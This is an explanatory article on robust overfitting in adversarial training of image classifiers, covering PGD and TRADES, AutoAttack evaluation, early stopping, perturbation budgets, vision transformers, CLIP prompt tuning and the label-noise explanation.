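# Robust overfitting in adversarial training: what happens, why, and what it has to do with input gradients

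## What are adversarial training and robust overfitting?

Adversarial training is a way of training a neural network so that small, deliberately chosen changes to its input do not change its answer. Instead of the original training images, it uses altered copies, which an attack algorithm keeps recomputing against the network's current weights. The method is one of the most effective defences known, but past a certain point, further training makes the network better at resisting attacks on its training images and worse at resisting attacks on new ones. Ordinary training mostly lacks this problem, which Rice, Wong and Kolter named robust overfitting in their 2020 paper, *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*.

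### Adversarial examples and the training objective

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier err. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed each pixel of a set of handwritten digits by a quarter of the brightness range. People can still read such digits, but one of the paper's networks misclassified 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training a network of the same kind on altered digits cut the error rate to 17.9%. Training on digits with random noise of the same size left it at 86.2%, so the direction of the change matters far more than its size.

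Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that most later work uses. For a finite training set it reads:

min over θ of (1/N) Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) ]

Here θ stands for all the network's weights, N for the number of training images, xᵢ for the i-th image as a list of pixel values and yᵢ for its correct class. The perturbation δᵢ lists the change to each pixel value, and ‖δᵢ‖∞ is the largest of these changes in absolute size. The perturbation budget ε is the most that any pixel value may change. L is the loss, normally the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the permitted perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is the training,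 which adjusts the weights to reduce the loss under that worst-case perturbation.

Mądry and colleagues wrote the objective as the average adversarial loss over the whole distribution of images, but training can only directly lower the average over the N training images. Robust overfitting occurs when further training lowers the average over those N images but raises the average over the whole distribution.

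### How projected gradient descent works

Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a large network, so training approximates it. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which works as follows for each image.

1. Pick a random starting point within the budget, by adding to each pixel value a random number between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the derivative of the loss with respect to every pixel value. Keep only the signs, and move each pixel value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
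3. Return to the budget: wherever a pixel value now differs from the original by more than ε, set the difference back to ε.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

In symbols, one round is x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) ), where ∇ₓL is the list of derivatives from step 2 and Π is the projection back into the budget. Suppose a pixel's original brightness is 100 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, with a budget of 8 and a step size α of 2. If the attack starts with the pixel at 105 and the derivative stays positive, the first round moves it to 107. The second moves it to 109, which the projection pulls back to 108, and it stays there in later rounds.

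An ordinary training step on the perturbed images then updates the network. By Danskin's theorem, this update lowers the worst-case loss if the attack has found the true maximum and the loss is smooth enough. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that neither condition quite holds for real networks, but in their runs the loss on perturbed training images still fell steadily. They also had some reason to trust the attack, because PGD reached similar loss values, with no outliers, from 100,000 random starts around each of a handful of test images. Each attack step needs its own gradient computation, so training with ten steps takes roughly ten times as long as ordinary training.

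Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) introduced TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. TRADES adds to the loss on the clean image a penalty for the largest difference an attack can produce between the network's outputs on the clean image and on a perturbed one. Raising the penalty's weight from 1 to 6 lowered their CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on clean images from 88.64% to 84.92% and raised its accuracy under a 1,000-step PGD attack from 48.90% to 56.43%.

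### The input gradient and what it bounds

The list of derivatives in step 2 is an input gradient. The term covers two different things. The gradient of the loss tells how the loss changes with each pixel value, and attacks normally follow it. The gradient of a class score tells how the network's raw output for one class changes, before the network turns its outputs into probabilities. With cross-entropy the two are related by a formula that Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, put to good use:

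∇ₓL = −(1 − p_y) ∇ₓz_y + Σ_{j≠y} p_j ∇ₓz_j

where z_j is the score of class j, p_j its probability and y the correct class. When the network is almost certain of the right answer, p_y is close to 1, all the other probabilities are close to 0, and the gradient of the loss nearly vanishes. The gradients of the scores need not shrink at all. A small loss gradient can therefore mean that the image is hard to attack, or merely that the network is very confident.

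The input gradient matters for robustness because of a short calculation. Write g for the gradient of the loss at x. To first order,

L(x + δ) − L(x) ≈ Σₖ gₖδₖ ≤ ε Σₖ |gₖ| = ε‖g‖₁

since no δₖ may exceed ε in size. The sum of absolute values, ‖g‖₁, is the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. The attack reaches this limit by setting every δₖ to ε times the sign of gₖ. That single step is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, of Goodfellow and colleagues. (If the budget instead limits the Euclidean length of δ, the same argument gives ε times the Euclidean length of g.)

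A linear score shows how small changes to many inputs add up. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of them, each weight has size 0.01, and ε is 8/255, or about 0.031. Changing one value by ε moves the score by about 0.0003. Changing every value by ε, each with the same sign as its weight, moves the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. If the signs were random, most of the changes would cancel, and the score would typically move by less than 0.02. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that the shift from an attack grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the change to any single pixel stays the same.

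The calculation is exact for a linear score, but for a network it holds only to the extent that the gradient stays roughly constant within the perturbation budget. PGD therefore recomputes the gradient at every step.

### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed inputs that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a specified attack, and robust error is the remaining share. Zhang and colleagues split robust error into inputs that the network misclassifies even without an attack and inputs that it classifies correctly but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for a change within the budget to push them across.

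Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack used. A network trained by Mądry and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly. It scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. When an attack fails on an image, a different attack might still succeed, so every measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true one.

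Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to find out how far off the limit can be. It runs four attacks on each image and counts the network as wrong on that image if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a loss that does not change when all the scores are multiplied by a constant. The third searches for the smallest change that alters the answer, and the fourth uses random search and no gradients. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of a network by Rice and colleagues from a reported 58% to 53.42%, and that of the TRADES network from 56.43% to 53.08%. The drop exceeded ten points for 13 of the 49 deterministic models tested. One network had 79.67% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack but 40.22% under AutoAttack. Its scores were so large that its loss gradient was zero at almost every pixel,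 and dividing the scores by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, made PGD effective again.

The best checkpoint is the saved copy of the network with the highest robust test accuracy at any time in the run, and the last checkpoint is the copy at the end. Picking the best checkpoint by its test score inflates that score, though apparently only slightly. When Rice and colleagues used 1,000 held-out training images to pick it instead, robust test error was 46.9% rather than 46.7%. The robust generalisation gap is robust accuracy on the training images minus robust accuracy on the test images. *Alleviating Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training With Consistency Regularization* (2022) uses this gap to quantify robust overfitting. It is a loose measure, because the gap also widens when training accuracy rises and test accuracy stays the same.

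### Smooth in the input, flat in the weights

Papers on robustness use "smooth" and "flat" in two senses, and much confusion follows from that. The first is about what happens when the input moves and the weights stay fixed. It has a slope, given by the input gradient g, and a curvature, given by the matrix H of second derivatives with respect to the pixel values:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

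Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, found that adversarial training greatly reduces this curvature. They also trained networks with a direct penalty on curvature and judged them about as robust as adversarially trained ones. In later tests with AutoAttack, the better of two such networks had a robust accuracy of 38.50%, against 44.04% for the adversarially trained network by Mądry and colleagues, so low curvature probably accounts for much of the robustness but not all.

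The other sense is about what happens when the weights move and the data stay fixed. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) defines it as the largest rise in average loss that any change Δ to the weights can cause, within a radius γ:

max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ γ of E[ L(θ + Δ, x, y) − L(θ, x, y) ]

A small value means a flat minimum. The definition says the loss there varies "smoothly", while Zhang and colleagues call an output "smooth" when it hardly changes as the input moves. *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?* (2024) refers to a "flatter input loss landscape".

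Sensitivity to the input and sensitivity to the weights are different even in a linear model. The score w·x has derivative w with respect to the input and x with respect to the weights. ReLU units pass positive values on and set negative ones to zero. In a network that uses them, multiplying one layer's weights and offsets by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten leaves the function and every input gradient unchanged, but it can greatly change the measured flatness in the weights.

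Some researchers have tried to prove that one implies the other. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) examines a published guarantee of adversarial robustness based on curvature in the weights, rescaled layer by layer. The paper constructs a counterexample, at a global minimum of the training loss, where the guarantee is wrong by a factor of more than 210. The guarantee uses only curvature and omits the slope for each example, which can be nonzero even where the average loss is at a minimum. Perturbed training adds another difficulty. According to *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025), the worst-case loss need not be smooth in the weights even when the network's outputs are, so the gradient of that loss can jump between neighbouring settings of the weights.

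### Robust overfitting and catastrophic overfitting

Most experiments on robust overfitting train a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images. The PreActResNet-18 is an 18-layer network in which shortcuts carry each block's input past the block. Rice and colleagues train it for 200 epochs (passes through the training set) against attacks of ten PGD steps, each of size 2/255, within a budget of 8/255. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, starts at 0.1 and drops tenfold at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150.

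Robust overfitting is a fall in robust test accuracy late in adversarial training, while robust training accuracy is still rising. Robust test accuracy typically jumps just after the first drop in the learning rate, peaks within a few epochs, and then declines until the end of the run. In a 200-epoch run in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025), it peaked at epoch 108. The decline is gradual, about eight percentage points for a larger network on CIFAR-10, and the last checkpoint is still far more robust than an ordinary network.

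Catastrophic overfitting is a different failure from robust overfitting, despite the similar name. It mostly affects training with one-step attacks, which people use because they take less compute. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) coined the term in *Fast is better than free*, where they found that FGSM from a random start could replace PGD in training, but only with the right step size. Accuracy against a strong PGD attack was 46.06% with a step of 10/255 and 0.00% with a step of 16/255. Clean accuracy didn't reveal the failure, since it was still 86.05% at the larger step.

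Andriushchenko and Flammarion, in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded the collapse during a 30-epoch run. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. They also compared the input gradient of the loss at each image with the gradient at a random point within the budget. The average cosine between the two, which is 1 when they point the same way, fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. FGSM, the training attack, gives the worst perturbation only if the gradient is constant over the budget, so by then it had stopped working. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, add that such a network tends to resist FGSM at some perturbation sizes, including the training size, and fail at sizes in between.

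Rice and colleagues distinguish robust overfitting from catastrophic overfitting, which can be detected by testing the training images with a stronger attack than the one used in training. Robust overfitting appears only on the test images, and the training attack is enough to reveal it. It can also occur without catastrophic overfitting. When they cut the FGSM step to 7/255, they prevented catastrophic overfitting, but robust test accuracy still declined late in training.

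## When does robust test accuracy fall, and by how much?

Rice and colleagues demonstrated robust overfitting by repeating the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and running it to the end. They trained a Wide ResNet, a 28-layer convolutional network with ten times the usual number of channels in each layer, against perturbations of up to 8/255. Robust test error fell to 43.2% just after the first learning rate cut, at epoch 100, then rose to an average of 51.4% over the last five of the 200 epochs, even though robust training error kept falling. Clean test error fell slightly over the same period, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so clean accuracy alone would not have revealed the overfitting.

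*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) examines the individual test images behind such a fall, using ResNet-18 networks from both PGD training and TRADES. These are the images that the best checkpoint classifies correctly under a 20-step attack and the last checkpoint does not. The last checkpoint still classifies them correctly when they are unperturbed, so a decision boundary that used to be farther away now lies within 8/255 of each image.

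### The size of the fall on different datasets

Rice and colleagues repeated the measurement on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-100 (small photographs in a hundred classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). On each dataset they ran one experiment that limited the largest change to any pixel value (ℓ∞) and one that limited the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation (ℓ2). In the table, the lowest error is the minimum over all epochs and the final error is the average over the last five. Errors are percentages of the test set, and the rise is in percentage points.

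| Dataset | Norm and budget | Lowest robust error | Final robust error | Rise | Clean error at the same two points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 6.6 | 10.2 → 10.0 |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 25.2 | 26.4 | 1.2 | 7.2 → 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 8.2 | 13.9 → 13.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4 | 31.1 | 2.7 | 11.3 → 11.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 6.7 | 47.3 → 45.9 |
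| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 56.8 | 62.5 | 5.7 | 37.5 → 39.9 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 | 22.8 | 37.0 → 50.5 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, probably 3 | 63.0 | 94.8 | 31.8 | 40.1 → 63.2 |

Robust error rose in all eight experiments, but the rows are not strictly comparable because the experiments also used different networks. The CIFAR-10 experiment under ℓ∞ used the Wide ResNet, the ImageNet experiments used a 50-layer ResNet, and the rest used a PreActResNet-18.

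The ImageNet figures are the largest and the least reliable. Rice and colleagues started from two publicly released robust networks and kept training them, and they could not find out how long or on what schedule the ℓ∞ network had already been trained. The curves were noisy, with a standard deviation of 8.9 points in the final ℓ∞ error over five epochs. This noise exaggerates the rise, because the table compares the best single epoch with an average. Clean error also rose by 13.5 and 23.1 points, which did not happen on SVHN or CIFAR-10, so these networks were getting worse at the task in general as well as losing robustness.

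The paper is also inconsistent about the ℓ2 budget on ImageNet, which it gives as 76/255 in a table, 128/255 in the text and 3 in an appendix. The later conference version by Rice and colleagues still has both smaller values. Their attack took seven steps of length 0.5, which is more than 76/255 and about equal to 128/255, so only a budget of 3 makes sense.

On SVHN and CIFAR-10, robust test error rises much less under ℓ2 than under ℓ∞, which may be partly because the ℓ2 attack is weaker. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 128/255, or 0.50.

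### Does the drop in the learning rate cause it?

The peak comes so soon after the first cut in the learning rate that the cut itself is an obvious suspect. To test this, Rice and colleagues trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with four gentler schedules:

- a reduction of 0.01 every 50 epochs, for 500 epochs;
- a straight line from 0.1 to 0.01 between epochs 100 and 150;
- a cosine curve from 0.1 to 0 over 200 epochs;
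- a "cyclic" schedule, in which the rate climbs to 0.2 and then returns to 0.

The error curves became smoother, but in most runs the robust test error still reached its minimum well before the end and then rose. The cyclic schedule's best checkpoint came near the end, but stretching the schedule to 300 epochs made both the best and the last checkpoint worse. None of the four schedules matched the stepped schedule's lowest error of 46.7%.

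Robust test error also rose after its minimum in three variants of the stepped schedule. Cutting the learning rate to 0.006 instead of 0.01 lowered the minimum to 46.0%, while cutting it only to 0.05 left the minimum at 49.3%. Starting from 0.5 instead of 0.1 gave a minimum of 51.0%.

Robust overfitting can begin without an abrupt cut in the learning rate. On SVHN, where training started at a rate of 0.01, robust test error under ℓ2 began to rise after the ninth epoch, before any cut. Rice and colleagues suggest that robust overfitting begins once the learning rate is below some threshold, and that the SVHN runs started below it. One ImageNet run fits this idea, since the ℓ2 network hardly changed until the rate fell to 0.001. Perhaps a low rate lets a network fit details of individual training images that larger updates would keep overwriting, but the schedule experiments do not test this.

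Training on a short schedule can end before robust test accuracy starts to fall. With one-step FGSM training and a cyclic schedule of 50 epochs, Rice and colleagues reached a final robust error of 53.22%. A 200-epoch run with the stepped schedule had a robust error of 53.7% at its best checkpoint and 59.8% at the end. The number of epochs still has to be right, because the network underperformed with too few and robust accuracy fell again with too many.

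Changing the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, does not remove the problem either. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) tests Muon, a recent optimiser that orthogonalises its updates. Muon made fast progress early in training, but in several runs the last checkpoint was far less robust than the best one. One possible cause the paper lists is that training sampled one norm at a time, while the test combined attacks under several norms.

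### Larger networks

In ordinary training, test error often falls, rises and then falls again as networks get larger, a pattern called double descent. Many researchers take this as a reason not to worry about overfitting. Longer training, like a larger network, allows a closer fit to the training data, so one might expect robust test error to fall again if training continued.

Rice and colleagues trained Wide ResNets of many widths to see whether size and training time have the same effect. Across widths, the final robust error followed a double descent, and it kept falling as the width factor increased beyond about 5. Within each run, though, the last checkpoint was always worse than the best. The error rose from 43.2% to 51.4% at width factor 10, and from 41.8% to 48.8% at width factor 20, the largest network their hardware could train. Doubling the width improved both checkpoints but only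 narrowed the gap between them from 8.2 to 7.0 points. The best checkpoint of the narrower network still had an error 5.6 points lower than the last checkpoint of the wider one.

Network size alone is therefore unlikely to explain robust overfitting. If it did, the gap should have grown with width.

### Penalties, augmentation and extra data

Rice and colleagues also tried the usual remedies for overfitting, again on CIFAR-10 with a PreActResNet-18. Two of them add a penalty on the weights to the loss. The ℓ1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, and the ℓ2 penalty, or weight decay, is proportional to the sum of their squares. Cutout masks a square patch of each training image. Mixup blends pairs of training images and their labels. The last remedy adds 500,000 unlabelled photographs to the training set, using labels predicted by an ordinary classifier (pseudo-labels).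 The table gives the best setting they found for each remedy.

| Remedy | Lowest robust error | Final robust error | Rise | Final clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 46.7 | 46.9 | 0.2 | 18.2 |
| ℓ1 penalty | 48.6 | 53.0 | 4.4 | 15.9 |
| ℓ2 penalty | 46.4 | 51.4 or 55.2 | 5.0 or 8.8 | 15.7 |
| Cutout | 46.7 | 48.8 | 2.1 | 16.8 |
| Mixup | 46.3 | 49.1 | 2.8 | 23.3 |
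| Pseudo-labelled images | 40.2 | 47.1 | 6.9 | 23.0 |

The row for the ℓ2 penalty has two values because the paper gives two final errors. The main table lists 55.2% and mistakenly repeats it as the difference, and the published version has the same mistake. An appendix lists 51.4%, but with a difference of 8.8 points, which matches only the 55.2%. The paper also describes the ℓ2 penalty as the best of the explicit penalties, which cannot be right at 55.2%, since the ℓ1 penalty reached 53.0%. The 51.4% is therefore more likely to be correct, which would make the rise about 5.0 points.

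Stronger penalties closed the gap between training and test error, but mainly by making the network worse on both. With the strongest penalties, the two curves coincided, but robust test error was higher than if training had been stopped at the right time. Cutout had the same trade-off, and longer patches reduced the fall in robust test accuracy without eliminating it. Mixup came closer to preventing the fall, and Rice and colleagues describe its error as still decreasing, though noisily, over training. Its drawback was a clean error of 23.3%.

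With pseudo-labelled images, the 6.9-point rise in robust error overstates the overfitting. The smoothed error curve was nearly flat, but error varied by almost ten points between epochs, so the lowest value was well below the average. The extra data seems to have prevented most of the fall in robust accuracy but made the results noisier. It was also the only remedy that clearly lowered the best error, from 46.7% to 40.2%, while the penalties, cutout and mixup lowered it by at most 0.4 points. Wei and colleagues note that later work also gained robustness from generated images, but used much more data and compute.

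### Early stopping and what it costs

Without extra data, no other remedy in the table beat stopping training at the right time. To choose that time, Rice and colleagues attacked their 1,000 held-out training images with PGD during training, and afterwards kept the checkpoint with the lowest robust error on them. That checkpoint's robust test error was only 0.2 points above the lowest of the run.

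A set of 1,000 images is small but large enough for early stopping. At an error of 47%, its sampling uncertainty is about 1.6 points, well below the rise in error that has to be detected. Early stopping may pick an epoch slightly before or after the true minimum, but the test error there is nearly the same.

Early stopping usually lowers clean accuracy only slightly. In the Wide ResNet run, it raised clean error from 13.4% to 13.9% and lowered robust error by 8.2 points. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports comparable figures for other networks on CIFAR-10. For a slightly deeper Wide ResNet, the best checkpoint had 0.25 points less clean accuracy than the last (86.58% against 86.83%) but 6.3 points more robust accuracy (55.83% against 49.52%). VGG-16, an older convolutional design, lost the most clean accuracy from stopping early, 1.66 points, and kept 5.5 points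 of robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100 under ℓ2, and in both ImageNet experiments, clean error rose together with robust error, so stopping early improved both.

Early stopping had also made published methods look better than they were. TRADES had a reported robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which researchers generally regarded as a real advance over PGD training. The TRADES paper described a 100-epoch schedule with the first learning-rate cut at epoch 75, but the released code stopped after epoch 76. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES for 200 epochs, its robust error reached a minimum of 44.1% and ended at 50.6%. (Under their own, slightly stronger attack the minimum was 45.0%, so the rise may be 5.6 points rather than 6.5.) They then stopped plain PGD training early and tested it with the same network design and attack as the TRADES paper. Its robust error was 42.3%, slightly better than the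 reported TRADES result, which suggests that much of TRADES's apparent advantage came from early stopping.

In one of the four TRADES runs under ℓ∞, robust test accuracy did not fall. That run trained the smaller PreActResNet-18 on the 100-epoch schedule. Rice and colleagues attribute this to the short schedule and the network's limited capacity.

Recent work still treats early stopping as the baseline. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) recommends early stopping based on robust accuracy on validation images. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports two checkpoints for every method, one chosen on a validation set and one from the end of training. With PGD training on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy again peaked just after the learning-rate cut at epoch 100. With BETA-AT, which gives the attack a different objective from the training loss, the two checkpoints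 performed about equally well.

### Small and large perturbation budgets

Robust overfitting depends strongly on the size of the perturbations used in training. In *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with perturbation budgets of 0, 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 (in units of 1/255) and tested each network at its own budget. Late in training, robust test accuracy fell markedly at the large budgets but not at the small ones. They found the same pattern on other datasets, with other networks and under other norms. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* also reports no fall for TRADES at small budgets.

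A budget of zero is ordinary training, so these runs cover the range from ordinary to adversarial training. Robust overfitting grows with the size of the perturbation rather than appearing as soon as the training images are perturbed, and any explanation has to account for this.

Above 8/255, the fall gets smaller again when measured in points. Wei and colleagues compared the best and last checkpoints for three budgets on CIFAR-10:

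| Budget | Best robust accuracy | Last robust accuracy | Fall in points | Share of the best accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 47.8% | 42.5% | 5.3 | 11% |
| 12/255 | 38.7% | 34.1% | 4.6 | 12% |
| 16/255 | 31.3% | 28.1% | 3.2 | 10% |

They interpret this as robust overfitting weakening at extreme budgets, and explain it by what the networks fail to learn in the first place. But the last column shows that the networks lose about the same share of their robust accuracy at each budget, which suggests that the drop is smaller at large budgets only because the networks have less robust accuracy to lose.

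### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Almost all these measurements come from convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Vision transformers instead split the image into patches and use a mechanism called attention to let each patch draw on every other patch. It is still unclear whether transformers lose more or less robustness late in training than convolutional networks do, because most existing experiments don't measure this.

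Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, tested longer training directly. They took two large transformers, ViT-B and Swin-B, pretrained to classify ordinary ImageNet photographs, and trained them adversarially for either 40 or 80 epochs. Neither network benefited from the longer run, which may even have reduced final robustness. But the learning rate first dropped at epoch 36 of 40, or 75 of 80, which left at most five epochs for robustness to decline. In the experiments of Rice and colleagues, the decline continued for a hundred epochs. The schedule Mo and colleagues used therefore works as a form of early stopping, and a mild fall under it is weak evidence of what would happen with much longer training after the drop.

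Without the pretraining, ViT-B underfit, reaching only about 30% robust accuracy on the training images. Pretraining raised its robustness by about 20 points. Some of the apparent resistance to robust overfitting in transformers may therefore be underfitting. Mo and colleagues also found that mixup made ViT-B more robust, whereas convolutional networks tend to need weight averaging to benefit from such augmentation.

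Gopal, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *SAFER* that transformers are especially prone to overfitting in adversarial training because they have many parameters and a complex structure. They fine-tune only the few layers they judge most at risk, and typically gain around five points in clean and robust accuracy. The gain shows that the usual training can be improved, but it does not measure any fall in robust accuracy from the best checkpoint to the last. The argument about parameter counts also fits poorly with the Wide ResNet results, where the wider network lost slightly less robust accuracy.

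There is some direct evidence that transformers can overfit in this way. Wei and colleagues compared the best and last checkpoints of a small transformer, DeiT-Ti, on CIFAR-10 and found that the features it relied on had changed in the same way as in convolutional networks. *Towards Efficient Adversarial Training on Vision Transformers* (2022) reports overfitting in three transformer families, LeViT, CaiT and ViT, although one small model, CaiT-XXS24, kept improving throughout. However, these networks trained against a one-step attack, which makes it harder to distinguish robust overfitting from catastrophic overfitting.

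Two related results do not establish when robust test accuracy falls. *Exploring the Relationship between Architecture and Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2022) concludes that convolutional networks tend to overfit to particular attacks, and that transformers often hold up better against several. This is a comparison between attacks, whereas robust overfitting is a decline over the course of training under a single attack. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) prove in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* that a simplified transformer can fit its perturbed training data almost perfectly and still have a robust test error near zero, if the perturbation budget is moderate and the signal in the data is strong enough relative to the noise. This is consistent with the absence of a fall at small budgets, but it does not predict whether ViT-B's robust test accuracy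 will fall at 8/255.

### Fine-tuned vision-language models

Vision-language models such as CLIP learn from hundreds of millions of captioned images, and classify a picture by comparing it with short texts such as "a photo of a dog". People often adapt them by prompt tuning, which replaces the text's fixed words with a few trainable vectors. In *Learning What Not to Learn*, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts on perturbed images and found a decline that they call "robust generalization overfitting".

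Despite the name, this is a different phenomenon from robust overfitting, which is a rise in robust test loss on the same classes that the network trained on. Chen and colleagues draw this distinction themselves. They tuned a CLIP model on some of the classes of Caltech101, a collection of object photographs, with a budget of 4/255, then measured robust loss on new images of those classes and on images of classes left out of tuning. On the classes seen in training, robust test loss fell or stayed level. On the unseen classes, it rose steadily, and so did the gap between robust and clean loss.

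Their explanation also doesn't depend on the training set being finite. In a two-dimensional example, they give each point a meaningful feature and a shortcut feature. The shortcut separates the seen classes by a wider margin, so adversarial training relies on it. In the unseen classes its sign is reversed, and robust accuracy there is 0%. More points from the seen classes would not help, because the shortcut works on all of them. In robust overfitting, by contrast, the training and test images come from the same distribution, and Rice and colleagues prevented most of the fall with extra images.

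The stable loss on seen classes could mean that CLIP's long pretraining protects it from robust overfitting. It could equally be due to the training method, because a handful of prompt vectors can memorise far less than the millions of weights in a Wide ResNet, and the perturbation budget of 4/255 is half the usual one. Adversarially training all of CLIP's weights at 8/255, for many epochs after the learning rate has dropped, would be a much harder test of whether pretraining protects it.

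## Does the network memorise labels that do not fit the perturbed images?

Adversarial training perturbs each image but keeps its one-hot label, so a perturbed cat photograph still has a target probability of 1 for "cat" and 0 for every other class. Several researchers trace robust overfitting to these labels. They think some perturbed images don't justify such certainty, and that late in training the network can fit the labels only by memorising those images one by one. If so, soft labels, which spread the probability over several classes, should prevent the fall in robust test accuracy.

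### Can a network memorise perturbed images?

A large network can fit ordinary training images even when their labels are random, but only by memorising the labels. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* tests whether this also holds for perturbed images by training a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with true labels and with random labels, at a perturbation budget of 8/255. With true labels, PGD training and TRADES both reached almost 100% robust accuracy on the training images. TRADES also did so with random labels, but PGD training failed to converge. The two methods differed in the same way on other datasets, networks and perturbation norms.

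The paper attributes the failure to unstable gradients. Between two nearby settings of the weights, the gradient of the worst-case loss can differ by up to 2εK more than the gradient of the clean loss, where K limits how fast the clean gradient changes with the image. TRADES is more stable because its loss has a separate term for clean images. In its first 25 epochs on random labels, clean training accuracy rose while robust training accuracy did not, so it memorised the clean images before their perturbed copies. PGD training also converged on random labels when it started with the clean loss and gradually shifted to the adversarial one.

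These experiments show that networks have enough capacity to memorise perturbed images, but not that memorising them causes robust overfitting. The paper relies on two other observations for the causal claim. First, robust test accuracy doesn't fall at small perturbation budgets, where a one-hot label should still suit the perturbed image. Second, the same training images tend to have high adversarial loss in different networks. For two networks trained from different random starts, Kendall's rank correlation between the rankings of training images by adversarial loss was 0.85, which means that about 92% of image pairs were in the same order in both rankings.

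Both observations could have causes other than mismatched labels. A larger perturbation budget makes the whole task harder, and an image can be hard because the network fails to pick out the right features, even if its label is clearly correct.

### How a perturbation could make a correct label wrong

Chengyu Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) make the idea more precise in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*. (Yinpeng Dong, who led *Exploring Memorization*, is someone else.) They assume that each image has a true probability of belonging to each class, which may be less than 1 if the image is ambiguous. An attack lowers the true probability of the original class but the training label stays the same, so some labels become wrong even though no annotator made a mistake.

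An example with two classes, cats and dogs, shows the size of the effect. Suppose the true log-odds of "cat" are 6 for a clear photograph and 3 for an ambiguous one, and an attack lowers them by 0.5 for every 1/255 of budget. Log-odds of s correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The table gives the expected number of wrong labels among 1,000 such images, all labelled "cat". The numbers are invented, but the theory predicts this pattern.

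| Original image | No perturbation | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (log-odds 6) | 2 | 7 | 18 | 119 |
| Ambiguous (log-odds 3) | 47 | 119 | 269 | 731 |

At 8/255, the true probability of "cat" for the clear image is 88%. If the labels followed this probability, the average cross-entropy loss would be lowest, at 0.37, for a network that assigns "cat" a probability of 88%. With the one-hot label, the loss instead keeps falling as the network's confidence in "cat" rises. A network that assigns "cat" a probability of 99.9% has a training loss of only 0.001, but its average loss would be 0.82 if the labels followed the true probabilities.

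Both networks still classify this image as "cat", so overconfidence on it does not by itself reduce accuracy. For the explanation to work, memorising some images must also worsen the network's predictions on others. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) provides evidence for this from labels that really were wrong. On a simple two-class problem made from handwritten digits, adversarial error increased with the share of wrong labels once the network was flexible enough to memorise them. In a related experiment, adversarial error rose sharply while ordinary test error grew much more slowly. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* likewise found that the gap between training and test accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, until training failed altogether.

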